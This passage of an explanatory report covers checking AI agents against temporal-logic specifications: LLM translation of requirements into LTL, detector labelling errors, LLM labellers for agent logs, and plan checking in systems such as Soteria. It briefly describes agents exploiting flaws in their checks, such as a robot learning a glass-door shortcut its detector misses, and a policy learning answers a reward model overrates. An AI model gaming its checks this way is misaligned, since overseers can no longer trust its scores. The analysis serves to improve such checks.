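Roy and Huang's program, described earlier, requires the user to judge only whether particular runs are acceptable. This is easier than the task in the capture-the-flag studies, which concerned every run a formula allows. But the program permanently discards every formula that conflicts with any answer, so a single wrong answer from a real user would eliminate the right formula. With 16 runs to judge and a 5% chance of error on each, a user would get them all right only 44% of the time. A version for real people would need to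 repeat some questions or keep formulas that conflict with a few answers.

### Translation by language models

Language models can now translate requirements from ordinary language into LTL, and researchers can check the translations automatically. A translation counts as correct if exactly the same runs satisfy it and the reference formula, even if the two are written differently.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into formulas. GPT-4o was already an old model by then. In one of its errors, the formula required an output as soon as the system entered a mode, but the original requirement did not.

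Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger benchmark in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. A program generated 1,475 formulas with up to 80 operators and propositions each and turned them into stilted English, which language models then paraphrased. The table shows the accuracy of the 2025 and 2026 translations without worked examples in the prompt. The paper doesn't specify the prompt for the robot instructions, so that one may have included examples.

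| Source | Model | Requirements | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | GPT-4o | aerospace systems | 44% |
| Bayat and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | generated formulas | 63% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | generated formulas | 68% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | instructions for a robot vehicle | 48% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Worked examples in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on the generated formulas to only 69%. An earlier benchmark with 43 formula templates had reported accuracies of about 95% to 100%, but Bayat and colleagues measured between 62% and 76% on the same requirements.

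Most task formulas are much simpler than the largest ones in this benchmark, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a typical robot task. But they may also be too optimistic, because the benchmark's English was cleaned up in a way that users' instructions are not. After inspecting the sentences that no model had translated correctly, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by more than nine points.

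The benchmark can also give a model a good score for a formula that is missing a G. One worked example is "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold", and its reference translation is prop_1 → G prop_2. That formula constrains prop_2 only if prop_1 holds at the first step. Many people would read the sentence as covering any step at which prop_1 holds, which requires G (prop_1 → G prop_2).

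*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. With a few examples in the prompt, the models translated most of the requirements almost perfectly. They did best when a requirement's phrases corresponded closely to LTL operators, even if the researchers had thought it looked hard. For one requirement, though, the models often swapped the "if" and "then" parts, the same error that noisy records produced in the inferred rule for the air conditioner.

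Bayat and colleagues' software translates each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. This should catch some errors, but the team hasn't measured how many. In the capture-the-flag results, though, English versions of the formulas did not make people significantly better at spotting bad ones.

The steps after translation worked much better. The software built a working controller for 97% of the correctly translated robot instructions that it could handle, and every one of these controllers satisfied its formula. But slightly more than half of the instructions were translated incorrectly, and a controller built from an incorrect formula could satisfy it every time and still do the wrong thing.

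### A detector that misses 5% of obstacles

A correct formula can still give a wrong score if the labelling function is wrong. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle, which the formula (not obstacle) U goal expresses correctly. If the detector that supplies the label "obstacle" misses 5% of obstacles, the robot can touch one of those, reach the goal, and still be scored as successful.

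For example, a robot might succeed in 80% of runs and hit one obstacle on its way to the goal in the other 20%. If the detector misses one collision in 20, 1% of all runs are failures counted as successes, and the measured success rate is 0.81 instead of 0.80. A designer who knows the detection rate can correct this by dividing the measured failure rate of 0.19 by 0.95, which gives the true failure rate of 0.20.

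This works only if the misses are random. Suppose instead that 5% of the obstacles are glass doors, and the detector misses all of them but nothing else. The robot can take a route with a 10% risk of hitting an ordinary obstacle, or a shortcut that goes through a glass door every time:

| Route | True satisfaction probability | Measured satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Past ordinary obstacles | 0.90 | 0.90 |
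| Through the glass door | 0 | 1.00 |

An agent that trains on the measured labels will choose the glass door. The detector's error rate is still 5% over all the obstacles in the building, but it is 100% on the route the agent has learned. A designer therefore has to measure the detector's accuracy on runs of the finished policy.

False alarms matter more in long runs. If a detector wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of steps, a robot that never touches one has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a false report, so it scores 0.37 on "never touch an obstacle". If the detector instead wrongly reports the goal in 1% of steps, a robot that never reaches the goal scores 0.63 on "reach the goal within 100 steps".

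In a task with several stages, a wrong label can also change what the agent does, because the policy uses the automaton's state. Suppose the key-and-door robot's sensor has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting the key at the start. When it does, the automaton moves to "has key", and the robot goes straight to the door without the key. The measured score is 0.95 × 0.729 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.738, which is higher than the 0.729 probability of success that the best policy can achieve. The robot's true probability of success is only 0.693.

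Running more tests with the same detector makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the detector's errors. A model checker has the same problem, since it computes the score from the labels it receives. The designer needs an independent check, such as a person watching recordings. If this person reviews 100 randomly chosen runs that counted as successes and finds no missed collisions, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such runs contain one.

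### Labelling what a language model does

Developers often train language models on a reward inferred from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on the reward model. As with other inferred rewards, a high score does not prove that the language model does what people want. The earlier work on driving instructions used temporal formulas to rank answers for training, but developers can also use formulas as a separate test of agents built on language models. These agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as a payment system. A shop might use a formula to require that its agent never ship a product before the customer's payment has gone through.

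Labelling is harder here than in a grid, where someone can list the facts that are true in each cell. A labeller has to decide whether a message confirms payment, for example, or whether it contains the warm greeting that a company requires. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a language model to assign these labels, but not to judge whether the whole rule is satisfied. Their system, TRAC, uses the labels to track what remains of the formula after each step, much like the automaton construction in the first section.

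Alamdari and colleagues tested this on logs of language-model agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and did science experiments in simulation. The agents had to follow rules such as delivering one package before another. In one set-up, a language model read the log and the rules in English and looked for violations. In the other, the model only labelled the steps, and TRAC tracked the formulas. TRAC with a small labelling model found violations more accurately than the largest models did alone. Perfect labels did not reliably help the models working alone, so their main difficulty was the order and timing of events.

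A second experiment isolated this difficulty. The models read lists of random events, such as "a red oval alongside a deer", and had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models became less accurate once the two events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. The strongest models handled this simple rule, but on a more complex one they also became less accurate as the gap grew and as the number of rules to check rose from one to 20.

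These results may exaggerate TRAC's advantage in practice. The verdicts treated as correct came from TRAC itself with perfect labels, whereas the judging models worked from English versions of the rules. If the two versions of a rule differed, a model that followed the English faithfully would lose marks. In the second experiment, the models also had no tools. An agent that can write and run code could check the order of events with a short program, dividing the work much as TRAC does. At least one of the large models in the first comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025.

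Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC never gives a wrong verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" if the labels are perfect, but a language model will mislabel some steps. Even if it labels 99.9% of steps correctly, about 18% of 200-step logs will contain at least one error. Many of these errors won't affect the verdict, but the proof doesn't cover logs that contain errors.

They also note that a reward model could serve as a labelling function. This would be a poor choice if the agent had trained on the same reward model, because the agent may have learned to produce the answers that the reward model overrates, and the test would repeat the mistake. Formulas and rewards inferred from the same demonstrations have a similar problem.

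*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system that avoids model-generated labels by reading facts directly from the record of tool calls, such as which tool the agent called and how much money it refunded. The system can check that approval came before a refund, and it always gives the same verdict on the same record. On four benchmarks, it was competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards. But it can label only what a fixed test can detect in the record. For example, it could check whether the agent's message contained the word "hello", but not whether the greeting was warm.

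Xiao and colleagues also use a version of LTL for finite runs, which suits finite logs. Under the rule "every request eventually gets a response", a request still open when the session ends counts as a failure.

### The right result by the wrong route

An agent can produce the result its user asked for and break a rule along the way. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, therefore assess two things: whether the environment ends up in the intended state, and whether the agent's actions obeyed the specification. One of their rules for an airline's agent is that it must check whether the customer has already flown any part of a booking before cancelling it. All four combinations are possible:

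| What the agent does | Intended final state | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, finds that the booking is unused, and cancels it | reached | obeyed |
| Cancels the right booking without checking, and is lucky | reached | violated |
| Looks up the booking and stops | not reached | obeyed |
| Cancels the wrong booking without checking | not reached | violated |

The lucky agent and the careful one leave the database in the same state, so they can't be distinguished by a test of the final state. An agent that does nothing would get a perfect score on a test of the rules alone.

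He and colleagues' system, Soteria, checks the agent's plan against the rules in advance and then refuses any tool call that would break them. On 207 tasks with four language models, no run violated a specification, while the best alternative complied in 93% of cases. The perfect score follows from the design, since refusing every call would achieve it too. The task success rate, which averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternative, is better evidence that the system is useful.

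Separate averages for task success and rule compliance do not show how often an agent achieves both. If it reaches the intended state in 60% of tasks and obeys the rules in 93%, it could do both in between 53% and 60% of tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the August 2026 survey, uses a "safe success rate" that counts only tasks in which the agent does both. In one study in the survey, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

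A single formula can combine the two standards, as (not obstacle) U goal does, and its satisfaction probability is then a safe success rate. The separate scores are still useful because they show which part went wrong. Soteria's rules also go beyond ordinary LTL. One requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. LTL has only true-or-false facts, so it can't directly compare the reservation numbers in two calls.

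The score for obeying the rules still depends on how well the written specifications capture them. In Soteria, a language model drafts the specifications from the company's policy, and the researchers then check the draft against each clause, correcting errors and filling gaps. If they missed a clause, an agent could break it in every run and still score 100%.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of requirements correctly into PDDL, a language for planning problems. Checking agents while they run is the most mature way to enforce rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. The survey gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, and it concludes that further research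 is likely to change the figures substantially.

Two of the open problems the survey ranks highest are enforcing safety over whole plans and translating requirements into formal specifications without changing their meaning. Soteria, which appeared three months later, makes progress on the first by verifying plans before the agent acts, but it still relies on people to check the translation.
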